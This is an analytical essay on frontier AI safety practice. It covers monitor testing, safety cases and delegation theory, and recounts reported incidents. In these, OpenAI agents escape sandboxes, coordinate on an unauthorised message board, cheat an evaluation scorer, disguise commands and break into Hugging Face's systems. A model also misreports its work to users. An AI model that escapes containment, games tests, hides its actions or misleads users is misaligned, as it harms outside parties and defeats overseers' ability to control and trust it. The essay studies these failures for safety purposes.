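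To find out, the engineers need held-out cases, meaning examples nobody used in designing the fix. Ideally these would include a different kind of failure. For example, the engineers could develop the monitor on cases where the model published something without permission, then test it on cases where the model tried to get private answers. If the monitor did badly, they would know that it had learned to recognise only one kind of misconduct. If they then used those cases to improve it, they would need new ones for the next test.

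Measuring a monitor's miss rate also takes many held-out cases. If a monitor catches all of 20 representative held-out cases, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 14% at the usual 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 cases without a miss. A careful company should never have 300 serious incidents to draw on, so it would have to simulate most of the cases, and a model may detect the simulation.

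Chance can also make a new safeguard look more effective in a replay than it is. OpenAI notes that a model won't necessarily repeat the same misaligned action in the same situation. Suppose a model misbehaves in 30% of its attempts at each of 20 tasks, and engineers choose those tasks because it misbehaved once on each. If they run every task again without changing anything, the model will misbehave on only about 6 of them, and the rest will appear fixed. The engineers can avoid this mistake by running each task many times with both the old and the new safeguards.

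The weeks after OpenAI restored access are better evidence in one respect, because staff were presumably giving the model new work, but the size of that advantage depends on how much they used it. If the model seriously circumvented its safeguards in 1 of every 1,000 sessions, there would be a 61% chance of seeing no such case in 500 sessions. OpenAI also had to rely partly on the new monitor to detect any problems, and the monitor's own reliability was in question.

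### Does patching leave the cause in place?

Zvi Mowshowitz praises OpenAI for taking the model offline and describing the problem candidly, but he thinks the company mostly treated symptoms. In his view, the underlying fault is that the model puts finishing its task above its instructions and the user's obvious wishes. He finds it hard to believe that the model had forgotten it wasn't supposed to escape. The scanner case supports this view, since the model knew it was getting around a restriction.

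A monitor can stop more of these attempts without making the model less inclined to try. Mowshowitz had hoped to read that the model now rarely attempted misaligned actions. He expects more capable models to find routes that the monitor's designers never imagined. He thinks iteration can work if a company uses each failure to find the underlying problem, but if it keeps patching the latest symptom, "you are sitting on a time bomb". He suggests that restarting training might be the right response, because otherwise the model may learn to hide its misconduct, though he admits that this currently looks like an unreasonably high bar.

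OpenAI had already argued that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior", so a developer needs several layers of protection, including testing before deployment, limited access at first, close monitoring, safeguards that can intervene, and the ability to pause or roll back. It also said that training the model itself to remember instructions kept it aligned during longer tasks.

The two sides would predict different rates of attempted misaligned actions on unfamiliar tasks, before any monitor steps in. If attempts became much rarer after the new training, OpenAI would have good evidence that it had reduced the cause. If attempts stayed as common as before and the monitor merely caught more of them, Mowshowitz would be right. OpenAI reported only that its safeguards caught more, so this doesn't settle the question.

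### The attack on Hugging Face

A developer can learn from a failure only if someone notices it, the damage stays contained, and people can recover. OpenAI's limited internal release was meant to provide these conditions. That same month, OpenAI's agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own, attacked Hugging Face, which hosts other developers' models and datasets.

OpenAI was running the cybersecurity evaluation ExploitGym on several models. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full ability, and relied on sandboxes to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet. The agents got around both forms of isolation and broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning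 and collaboration* (2026), by METR staff and a Redwood Research researcher, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

Flaws in the test helped to cause this. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some tasks were impossible. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93% were among those 198. The agents soon worked out how to produce the expected answers by cheating, but they believed the automatic scorer would also check how they got them. METR concluded that the hundreds of agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems did so mainly to learn more about the scorer. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how agents got their answers.

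OpenAI had several warnings. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission in late May. OpenAI's technical report adds that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and that staff traced it to ExploitGym but advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out an internal software service. Security staff blocked the weakness they had found, rebuilt the service, and let cybersecurity tests resume on 7 July. By 8 July, agents had reached the internet through a different weakness and started a new message board.

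This fits Mowshowitz's objection closely. OpenAI repaired what it had seen go wrong and ran the same test again, and agents found another way out within about a day. The people in charge of the repair didn't appreciate the significance of the message board, so they didn't fully understand the sandbox's weaknesses. Even a full understanding would not have been enough, because no repair to the sandbox could have removed the main model's tendency to cheat and probe its surroundings. OpenAI later found that it had sometimes rewarded the model for both during training.

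OpenAI was also slow to notice the attack. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) shows that the victim itself detected and contained the intrusion, and made it public on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data had been affected. OpenAI began investigating only on 19 July, after an alert about agents inside its own systems, and connected them to the attack a day later.

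OpenAI was already monitoring models' written reasoning in most of its internal coding work, but not in these evaluations. It says its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI also used what it learned from the investigation to make its monitoring better at finding this type of behaviour. If the current system includes those improvements, this is another fix judged on the incident used to develop it. OpenAI acknowledges that "future incidents may not resemble this one" and says its priority is to develop general techniques.

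JFrog, which makes the software service that the agents exploited, worked with OpenAI to validate patches, and the security company CrowdStrike helped OpenAI identify other improvements. But METR's investigators, who spent six days at OpenAI, did not assess its planned repairs, which were outside the scope of their work. The Decoder reports that METR has since called for independent investigations into whether a developer's countermeasures would reliably address the causes of an incident.

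### Who pays for the lesson?

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained credentials for several of its systems and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no evidence that they had tampered with the public models and datasets it hosts. But it had to rebuild machines, replace credentials, bring in forensic specialists and report the attack to the police. It first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but their safeguards couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker and blocked the work, so it used a freely downloadable model instead.

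Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, later asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing resources to help build cyber defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. The amount he requested doesn't measure the damage the attack did.

The attack also hurt OpenAI, which shut down the models involved and delayed other training. But OpenAI, unlike Hugging Face, had chosen to run the evaluation. A company that bears only part of the harm from its failures will tend to accept too many of them. Suppose that stopping a test for a week costs a developer $5 million, and that continuing carries a 10% chance of an incident that would cost the developer $20 million and outsiders $50 million. The developer's expected loss from continuing is only $2 million, so it saves money by continuing, even though it ought to stop because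 the total expected loss is $7 million.

After the attack, OpenAI revised its practices by fixing a consequence in advance, which leaves less room for this kind of calculation. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June, the staff on call had confirmed that agents were using an internal service as a message board, and they let the test continue. If the new rule had been in force and the alert had counted as severe enough, they would have had to pause the test two weeks before the breach.

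### Failures that nobody can undo

OpenAI quickly closed the public submission that its long-running model had made without permission. By then, other people working on the benchmark had seen the idea, and six later record-breaking entries cited it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. No harm came of it. But if the model had published instructions for making a dangerous virus, closing the page would have been just as ineffective, because a company can't pause or roll back what others have already copied.

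Learning from a failure makes the next one less likely, which is useful only if the first one is recoverable. Suppose each new model carries a 1% chance of causing an irreversible disaster. Over 30 models, the chance of at least one disaster is about 26%. A developer that revises its safeguards only after a disaster will leave the risk at 1% per model until one happens. Its clean record until then would also be weak evidence of safety, as the Nimrod's was.

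Smaller failures usually come first, and a developer that responds well to them may never have a large one, but only if people recognise the warnings and act on them in time. OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot", but its staff had already seen unauthorised internet access in late May, more than six weeks before the breach, and had further warnings in June and July.

Later warnings may be harder to see. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, gives her personal view that within six months, AI agents will probably be able to keep copies of themselves running secretly inside an AI company. She isn't sure there will be another warning as clear as the attack. She doesn't support the six-month forecast with a measurement.

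Her concern about concealment is better supported. In about 7% of the transcripts METR examined, agents disguised some of the commands they ran. These were small tests, and the agents were trying to deceive the automatic scorer, but Cotra points out that the same techniques can alter records that people read. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its own graders and monitors see. The agents also discussed their plans openly on the message board, which agents trying to deceive people would have had reason to avoid.

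Karnofsky wrote in 2024 that it may be impossible to get solid answers about AI and weapons until models clearly pose the danger, and that the risk may already be significant by then. He sees this as a reason to start early with imperfect practices and improve them. A company can use failed tests and near misses to do this, but it can't wait for its last protection against a catastrophe to fail before learning whether it works. It has to judge that protection beforehand, using simulations, less serious failures and an argument for why these are a reliable guide.

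## Can a safety case be written for a system that is not yet understood?

Nobody can yet explain in detail how a frontier model produces its answers, so developers have to argue that their models are safe without such an explanation. They can show that a model is too weak to carry out an attack while knowing very little about its inner workings, but they need to know far more to show that a capable model won't carry one out.

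### What the decision-maker has to understand

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) says that someone who approves an AI system needs to understand the decision, the reasons for framing it that way, the system in its surroundings, and the argument that the system is safe. The paper takes its idea of understanding from the philosopher Catherine Elgin. On her account, a person who understands a subject holds a connected body of information that is based on fact, responds to evidence, and supports new conclusions.

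A safety argument must be consistent and rest on evidence, and the developer must explain any conflict with outside knowledge. The argument doesn't have to be true in every detail. Engineers routinely use simplified models, and Barrett and colleagues accept these if they are "true enough" for the decision. In the hacking example, the developer uses 100 small practice networks to stand in for the networks of real companies, so it has to explain why the differences don't affect its conclusion.

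A good safety case used to be evidence that its writers understood the system. Barrett and colleagues think it is becoming weaker evidence, because companies work under time pressure and can use AI to generate documents that look coherent. They want the decision-maker to show that they can explain the argument, reason with it, use it to make predictions, challenge it and revise it. The decision-maker should also list what they don't understand and say whether it matters. The researchers tried the method on an imaginary robotics company, but have not yet tested any real decision-makers.

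### Inability, control and trustworthiness

*Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts safety arguments by what is supposed to prevent a catastrophe. In an inability argument, the developer claims that the model couldn't cause one in any realistic setting, even without safeguards. A red team, playing the part of attackers, works out how a user or the model itself might cause harm. It then designs tasks the model would need to be able to do to cause that harm, and shows that the model fails them even after training on them.

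In a control argument, the developer accepts that the model might be able to cause a catastrophe and claims that the safeguards would prevent it. For example, a model might be able to develop a weapon if it had free access to the internet, but monitoring would stop it. Clymer and colleagues cautiously assume that some users and some copies of the model will try the best strategy open to them. The red team has to show that these strategies fail.

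A trustworthiness argument applies to a model that could cause a catastrophe despite the safeguards. The developer claims that it won't, because it reliably behaves as intended. Good behaviour in tests may not show this, since users may put the model in situations the evaluators never tried. The model may also misbehave badly on inputs that are too rare to turn up in testing but common enough to occur among millions of users.

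| Argument | What the developer has to know | What would end its validity |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The main routes to serious harm, and whether the tests bring out the model's full ability | Further training, better tools or prompts, or an easier route to harm |
| Control | The best attacks that users or the model could make on the safeguards | A new way around the safeguards, a model that is better at evading them, or wider access |
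| Trustworthiness | Why the model behaves well, and whether it would do so in unfamiliar situations | Retraining, new kinds of use, or signs that it behaves differently in tests |

Clymer and colleagues expect developers to rely first on arguments from inability, then control, then trustworthiness. Eventually people may have to defer to AI advisers about whether other AI systems are safe, but they would first need an argument that the advisers are trustworthy. So developers will need to understand their models better as the models become more capable and perhaps harder to understand. Clymer and colleagues rated 16 example arguments on practicality, strength and how well they would work for very powerful systems, and none got full marks on all three. They think trustworthiness arguments for advanced systems will probably require fundamental research advances.

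Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI rated both models Critical for hacking ability, so the company can no longer make the simplest safety argument for cybersecurity, that the models are too weak to be dangerous. OpenAI also reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did, which makes a trustworthiness argument harder. In some tests the newer model was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning, which weakens a control argument.

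Clymer and colleagues would limit every safety case to a fixed period, after which the developer would need a new assessment. They also want auditors to keep checking the case during that period and withdraw approval if new evidence undermines it. Both rules are useful, because an expiry date catches gradual changes that nobody has reported, and continuous checks catch sudden ones.

### Working through a cyber inability case

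*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed public example of an inability argument. It comes from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, and the British government's AI institute. A developer would use the template to argue that its model doesn't create an unacceptable cyber risk because its hacking ability is too limited. Goemans and colleagues give no number for acceptable risk because they think that nobody can yet estimate such risks reliably, and that giving one would make the argument look more rigorous than the evidence supports.

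The developer starts with risk models, each of which specifies an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, a person with some technical knowledge but no security expertise uses the AI model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure, such as a power grid. The AI model must not raise this person to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice". Goemans and colleagues tell developers to begin with the easiest attacks, because a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.

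Next the developer chooses proxy tasks, which are exercises that stand in for the real attack. The template uses two sets of "capture the flag" challenges, one for finding flaws and one for exploiting them. Contestants must find a string of text hidden in a computer system, so a program can check the answer. To set the pass mark, the developer needs to know how well non-experts and apprentices do without the model. The developer must also avoid choosing tasks that it already knows the model does badly.

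The evaluation can then test the model working alone, working with occasional hints from an evaluator, or helping people who attempt the tasks themselves. Trials with people are expensive, and volunteers may be less determined than real attackers. The developer must also show that it tried hard enough to bring out the model's ability. For the most dangerous attackers, this means improving the prompts, tools and training until further effort brings little gain.

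If the model stays below the pass mark in every set-up, the developer concludes that it doesn't give this attacker the forbidden help. The developer can conclude that the model poses no unacceptable risk of conventional cyberattacks only after repeating the process for other attackers, methods and targets.

A developer could write much of this before it trains the model:

| Step | What it can write before training | What would reopen the step |
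|---|---|---|
| Risk model | Attackers, methods, targets, and the level of skill that the model must not provide | A new type of attack, or news of methods that governments had kept secret |
| Proxy tasks | The tasks, the scores of unaided people, and the pass mark | Leaked tasks, or evidence that a low-scoring model still helps attackers |
| Evaluation | The set-ups, the scoring rule, and the minimum effort to bring out ability | Better software or prompts, or signs that the model underperforms on purpose |
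| Conclusion | The rule for combining results, and the procedures for revision and emergencies | A score above the pass mark, a more open form of release, or misuse that monitoring detects |

Suppose, using invented figures, that non-experts alone solve 10% of the tasks and apprentices solve 30%. The developer requires scores below 20%, to leave a margin for improvement after release. The model solves 12% alone, and non-experts with the model solve 18%, so it passes. Six months later, someone publishes better software for running the model, and with it the model solves 24% alone. The developer has to reopen the safety case even though the model hasn't changed.

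One part of the 2024 template already needs this treatment. Goemans and colleagues thought it very unlikely that the models of the time could deliberately underperform in a test, and treated the possibility as hypothetical. A developer can't simply copy that assumption into a case for a model that often recognises tests. Recognising a test removes one reason for thinking the model couldn't hide its ability, though it doesn't prove that the model is doing so.

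The template is weakest on new kinds of attack, because a developer can't set tasks for an attack that nobody has imagined. Goemans and colleagues instead ask for evidence that the developer would notice such an attack, revise the safety case and take the model offline quickly if necessary. As Feakins and colleagues complained, no argument connects this evidence to the claim that the model poses no risk from new attacks. The evidence can only show that the developer would respond to one. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that harm could occur before anyone responds, and that companies have strong incentives not to shut a model down.

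### What a clean test record can prove

Testing is more straightforward when a developer knows what kind of failure it is looking for. If a model fails each trial with probability p, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e⁻ᵖⁿ for small p. This chance is 5% when pn = ln 20, or about 3, so after n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. If the true rate were higher, the chance of seeing no failures would be less than 5%.

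A monitor would have to catch about 300 test incidents without a miss to show that it misses less than 1% of them. A limit ten times lower takes ten times as many trials, so a limit of 0.01% would take about 30,000. Even 0.01% may be too high for a popular product, since a model that carried out 10 million tasks a day could fail 1,000 times a day without exceeding it. A developer using only this method would need about 30 million simulated years of use without a catastrophe to support the one-in-ten-million yearly risk of catastrophe in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues.

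The trials also have to be independent. Suppose a developer reaches 30,000 trials by running 300 different tasks 100 times each. If the model always fails on certain tasks and never on others, the repeats add no information, and the bound is still about 1%.

The bound also holds only if real use resembles the tests. Suppose 0.5% of real tasks are of a kind the developer never tested, and the model fails on 10% of them. The overall failure rate is then at least 0.05%, five times the bound that 30,000 trials without a failure seemed to establish. Even a million more trials of the kinds already tested would not reveal the problem.

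People who want a model to fail increase the risk because they can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 0.01% chance of success, a user who makes 1,000 attempts has a 9.5% chance of succeeding at least once. Clymer and colleagues point out that users may collectively put far more effort into breaking a model's safeguards than its evaluators did.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* accepts that some serious failures may be too rare to appear in ordinary use. OpenAI now also uses AI agents as auditors, which repeatedly change a task to find conditions under which a model misbehaves. This search can find a rare failure much faster than random trials. But a search that finds nothing doesn't give a 3/n bound, because the auditors don't choose trials the way users choose tasks.

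OpenAI also compared tests with real use. Models that often engaged in what it calls "metagaming" respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use. The tests therefore helped OpenAI compare models, even though a score did not show how often a model would fail outside the test.

### Is the problem missing knowledge or neglected practice?

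The British AI Safety Institute, as it was called until February 2025, wrote that "we can't yet write full and correct safety cases". Buhl, Hilton and colleagues explain in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?* that researchers don't know how to word the main claim, how to quantify their confidence in an argument, or how far test results generalise. Goemans and colleagues also thought that a case covering every risk of a frontier model throughout its life was not feasible in 2024.

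Overall confidence in a safety case can be low even if each part looks good. Goemans and colleagues note that their template treats a claim as either true or false, although a developer would be more confident in some claims than in others. If a conclusion depends on ten independent claims and the developer is 95% confident in each, the chance that all ten are true is about 60%.

Feakins and colleagues put more of the blame on AI researchers. Researchers justify safety cases by pointing to their use in aviation and nuclear power, but Feakins and colleagues think this history supports the method only if researchers also adopt the techniques those industries use. One of these is to let the safety case guide development. For a frontier model, that might mean changing the training data to limit its knowledge of weapons, or rejecting a design before it is built because it would make the model's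 reasoning harder to read.

They also object to splitting the work into a separate case for each stage, such as a "pretraining safety case", because decisions at one stage affect the risks at the next. They criticise the suggestion that arguments about a company's safety culture matter only for weaker systems. They argue that a more capable and less transparent model needs a more careful organisation around it.

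The criticism is strongest when applied to development, because Clymer and colleagues say they focus on deployment and the cyber template is also meant for deployment decisions. It is less fair when applied to what happens after deployment, since Clymer and colleagues want auditors to monitor cases continuously and the cyber template includes procedures for revision and emergencies.

Better development practice would not fill all the gaps in knowledge. An aircraft engineer can calculate how much stress a part will bear and choose a stronger material. AI developers choose the training data and rewards, but they can't yet calculate from these how a model will behave in an unfamiliar situation. Records of careful development would show that a developer had considered a hazard and tried to reduce it, but testing would still be needed to show whether the attempt worked.

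### Does an incomplete case still help?

A developer that can't write a complete safety case could still write down the argument it has. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) recommends this for models that companies use internally. It treats a safety case as an organised assessment of the available evidence that others can examine and dispute, and does not require a formal proof.

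The main benefit of writing such a safety case is that it exposes gaps. In the cyber template, Goemans and colleagues mark some claims as assumptions without evidence, including the claim that they have identified every important reason why a test might understate a model's ability. A reviewer can challenge that assumption directly, whereas a list of test scores would not reveal that the conclusion depends on it. Barrett and colleagues also found that their exercise changed the imaginary company's plans. The company wanted an AI agent to write code for robots that work alongside people, and part of its safety argument relied on being able to shut the agent down. One objection was that by the time of a shutdown, robots the company had sold might already contain some of the agent's code.

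But an incomplete case may give people a false sense of security. Buhl and colleagues cite critics who raise this objection to safety cases in general, because a good case is very difficult to write or review. Feakins and colleagues warn of "paper safety", in which a document merely confirms a decision the organisation has already made, much as happened with the Nimrod. A detailed diagram of claims and evidence may look more convincing than a page of test scores, even when both rest on the same weak assumption.

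A narrow claim can mislead in a similar way. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* suggests that a developer should argue that using a new model internally adds no meaningful risk beyond that of AI systems already available to the public. This is easier than showing that the total risk is acceptable, but small increases accumulate. If each new model adds 5% to the existing risk, the risk more than doubles after 15 models, even though no single increase looks large.

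Whether an incomplete safety case does more good than harm depends mainly on how managers respond to its gaps. If they treat the system as unsafe until someone fills the gaps, writing the case can only delay or improve a release. If they release the system anyway, the case may give them too much confidence. So before writing the case, a developer should decide which gaps would block a release and name someone with the power to enforce that decision.

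### OpenAI's safety cases for training

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Eight days earlier, a model in training had used a network misconfiguration to reach the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that these documents should ideally be full safety cases. But it calls this an "aspirational north star", because models develop new and complex behaviour as they become more capable, which makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI expects its guidelines to change as it learns more.

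Several of OpenAI's proposed guidelines for training frontier AI would fix a consequence before anyone knows the result, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report. Several senior managers, including a research leader, the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review the safety case for a training run, and each could veto the run. The run would pause automatically if staff didn't acknowledge a high-priority safety alert within a set time. The managers responsible for a run would also answer for its safety case in their performance reviews.

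The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* explains that developers should track how often a model recognises that it is in a test and set "blocking thresholds", which stop the work when a measurement crosses them. A test-based argument that a model is trustworthy weakens as the model recognises more of the tests, so the thresholds would make low evaluation awareness a condition for the argument to be valid.

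Other guidelines protect the evidence. Developers should store records of agents' actions where nobody can alter them, and automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning. If graders could reward or penalise the reasoning, training might teach the model to hide its intentions from monitors that read that reasoning.

Giving several people a veto makes it more likely that someone will stop a dangerous run. If three reviewers each had an independent 50% chance of spotting a fatal flaw, at least one would spot it 87.5% of the time. OpenAI's reviewers would not be independent, because they would read the same document and work under the same commercial pressure. Mowshowitz welcomes the vetoes but would extend them to the board and technical staff, so that one level of management doesn't hold all the power.

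Mowshowitz calls the guidelines a good list to aim for, but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He is right, since a developer would still have to explain why these practices make a particular run safe enough. The guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning and leave out deployment. Mowshowitz also wants an attempted violation to count as an incident even if a safeguard stops it.

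OpenAI went further on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which said that the company had introduced safety cases and now required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and another before release. During research, OpenAI relies heavily on isolation and monitoring because it can't yet count on the model's alignment. It cuts its training systems off from the internet and has its strongest models try to break out. Once a model has more access, OpenAI relies more on the model's alignment and on other safeguards.

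In Clymer and colleagues' terms, OpenAI starts with a control argument and relies more on trustworthiness as the model gets closer to public release. This order is sensible because it lets the company study a model before it has to trust it. It also means OpenAI relies most, at the point when the most people can use the model, on the argument that requires the most understanding.

Some of that understanding may come from outside. OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with four organisations to assess its models and safeguards, as Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people at OpenAI for four months to test four claims:

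- training did not reward models for subverting their developer's intentions
- strong tests do not bring out such behaviour
- models have not attempted it during internal use
- monitors could detect the reasoning behind it

If the first three claims held, they would support a trustworthiness argument, and the fourth would support a control argument. Apollo will publish its conclusions and list the questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Mowshowitz approves of the choice of assessors, but says the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

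Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have since suggested a similar requirement for the whole industry. Developers would have to prove that their safeguards are adequate each time a model is about to pass a set capability limit. At the first limit, they would mainly have to show that they can still monitor the model, since OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as capabilities increase. OpenAI wants to base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. But its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity figures are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning.

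### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which would have replaced a model less than a month old. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, told The Wall Street Journal that the new model had done worse than GPT-6 Astra on deception and on staying within its authority. It did not always tell users truthfully what it had or hadn't done. It also carried on with tasks without asking permission and sometimes turned to outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe. OpenAI hoped to train later models from the same base model.

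OpenAI does not appear to have published the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra failed. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets thresholds for what a model can do in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, but Jain objected to how the model behaved. OpenAI had also published the Model Spec, which contains principles for how its models should behave, but a principle against misleading users doesn't set the rate of misleading behavior at which OpenAI will refuse to release a model.

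OpenAI's decision shows that a company can hold back a model even without a public pass mark. But Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business, because the model would not have been good for users. Safety and product quality both favoured holding it back, so the decision is little evidence of what OpenAI would do with a deceptive model that customers wanted.

OpenAI may have used a rule that a new model must behave no worse than the one before. A developer can adopt such a rule in advance without knowing what level of misconduct is acceptable, though it offers little protection if the earlier model was already unsafe. OpenAI does not seem to have applied the rule strictly to the next release, GPT-6.2 Astra, which did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. OpenAI disclosed this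 and released the model. It may have had good reason to treat this fault as less serious than those of GPT-6.1 Astra, but outsiders can't check that without knowing what it considered acceptable.

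## When is a fixed rule better than later judgement?

Someone who judges a model's safety later will know more than whoever writes a rule today, but may also be under more pressure to release the model. Economists study this trade-off as a problem of delegation. A principal, such as a regulator or a company's owner, leaves a decision to an agent who is better informed but wants something slightly different. The principal can't remove the difference by paying the agent, so it can only limit the agent's options.

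Bengt Holmström posed the problem of which choices to permit a decision-maker in 1977 and returned to it in *On The Theory of Delegation*. According to *Relational Delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2004), he proved that a best set of permitted choices exists but didn't work out what it was. Melumad and Shibano (1991), who had firms, regulators and politicians in mind, solved the case where every situation is equally likely in *Communication in Settings with No Transfers*. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) gave general conditions under which the principal should allow any choice within a range, and showed that they hold when the two sides want similar enough things. In a company's budget, the limit is often a cap on a manager's spending, but in safety, where the worry is that the decision-maker will require too little, the equivalent is a minimum.

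### An illustration

The following example uses invented numbers to illustrate the trade-off. The right strictness for a safety standard, s, lies between 0 and 1, and today every value in that range seems equally likely. A decision-maker will later learn s exactly but will prefer a level b lower than s, perhaps because safeguards are expensive. The loss is the squared distance between the chosen level and s, so doubling the error quadruples the loss. The decision-maker may choose a level below 0 unless a rule forbids it.

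If the rule-writer has to fix one level today, without knowing s, the best choice is 0.5, and the average loss is 1/12, or about 0.083. A later decision-maker with full discretion always chooses s − b and loses b². The fixed rule therefore does better only when the bias b is greater than about 0.29, which is more than a quarter of the whole scale.

That figure assumes the decision-maker eventually learns everything. If later evidence removes only half the uncertainty (measured by the variance), the loss from discretion is b² + 1/24, and the fixed rule does better once b exceeds about 0.20. When evidence stays as ambiguous as Anthropic's biology results, a developer gains less by waiting.

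### Where to set a minimum

The rule-writer can also fix a minimum, m, and let the decision-maker be stricter. The best value of m follows in five steps:

1. The decision-maker goes above the minimum only if s − b is greater than m, which means that s is greater than m + b. This happens with probability 1 − m − b and loses b² each time, adding b²(1 − m − b) to the average loss.
2. In all other cases the decision-maker chooses m and loses (s − m)². Integrating this from s = 0 to s = m + b gives (m³ + b³)/3.
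3. The average loss is therefore L(m) = (m³ + b³)/3 + b²(1 − m − b).
4. As m rises, L(m) changes at the rate m² − b². It falls while m is below b and rises afterwards, so the best minimum is m = b.
5. Substituting m = b gives (2/3)b³ + b² − 2b³, which is b² − (4/3)b³.

This holds for b up to 0.5. With a larger bias, the decision-maker would never want to exceed a minimum of 0.5, so the best minimum is equivalent to the fixed rule.

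| Bias b | Fixed at 0.5 | Full discretion | Minimum at b | How often the minimum constrains the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.010 | 0.009 | 20% of cases |
| 0.2 | 0.083 | 0.040 | 0.029 | 40% of cases |
| 0.4 | 0.083 | 0.160 | 0.075 | 80% of cases |

The minimum constrains the decision-maker when s is below 2b, and the right level in those cases averages b. A minimum of b is therefore the best guess when it replaces the decision-maker's judgement. It helps most when b is about 0.29, where the loss is 0.083 under either the fixed rule or discretion and 0.051 under the minimum. It helps less when the bias is small, because there is little to correct, or large, because the minimum then works almost like a fixed rule.

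A minimum is also never worse than fixing the same level outright, because the decision-maker goes above it only when the right level is higher still, and doing so always reduces the error. This holds even if some values of s are more likely than others, but only if the decision-maker is biased towards too little strictness.

A minimum that is too high can still be worse than none. Setting L(m) equal to b² shows that a minimum beats full discretion only if it is below 2b. With b = 0.2, a minimum of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.056, compared with 0.040 under discretion. A regulator can therefore misjudge the bias to a limited extent and still do better than full discretion.

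### If nobody knows the probabilities or the bias

Nobody can say that every level of strictness is equally likely to be right. Alonso and Matouschek (2004) show that a single limit is also the best rule for most common probability distributions when the bias is small. They describe an exception. In the safety example, if strict levels were much more likely to be right than lax ones and the bias were large, the principal should fix one level.

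*Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses no probabilities and looks for the rule with the smallest worst-case loss. If the rule can't involve chance, the smallest achievable worst-case loss is b² for a bias b up to 0.5, and 0.25 for any larger bias. Full discretion achieves b², but so does a minimum at b, because the final choice is never more than b away from s. A rule-writer who distrusts the probabilities therefore does no worse in the worst case with this minimum than with full discretion. Choosing the rule at random can lower the worst-case loss, from 0.25 to about 0.17 when b is 0.5, but a regulator would struggle to defend choosing a safety standard by lottery.

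The bias is also hard to know. *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias* finds that a principal who is sufficiently averse to large errors should give every agent the same limit. In the example, if the bias b is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.3, the best single minimum is about 0.22, with a loss of 0.033. Knowing the bias in each case would reduce the loss only to 0.031.

### Why an unbiased planner may abandon the plan

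A fixed rule can be better than discretion even when the decision-maker has no bias. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the example of a government that would prefer nobody to build houses on a flood plain. But once the houses are there, its best choice is to protect them with dams and levees. People foresee this, so they build the houses and the government builds the dams. The government would have done better with a law against building there, even though its goals never changed and each of its decisions was sensible at the time.

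Time inconsistency occurs when the best plan beforehand is no longer the best choice when the time comes to carry it out. Patents are an example. Once an invention exists, the public would gain most if anyone could copy it, but fewer people would invent things if they expected the government to allow that.

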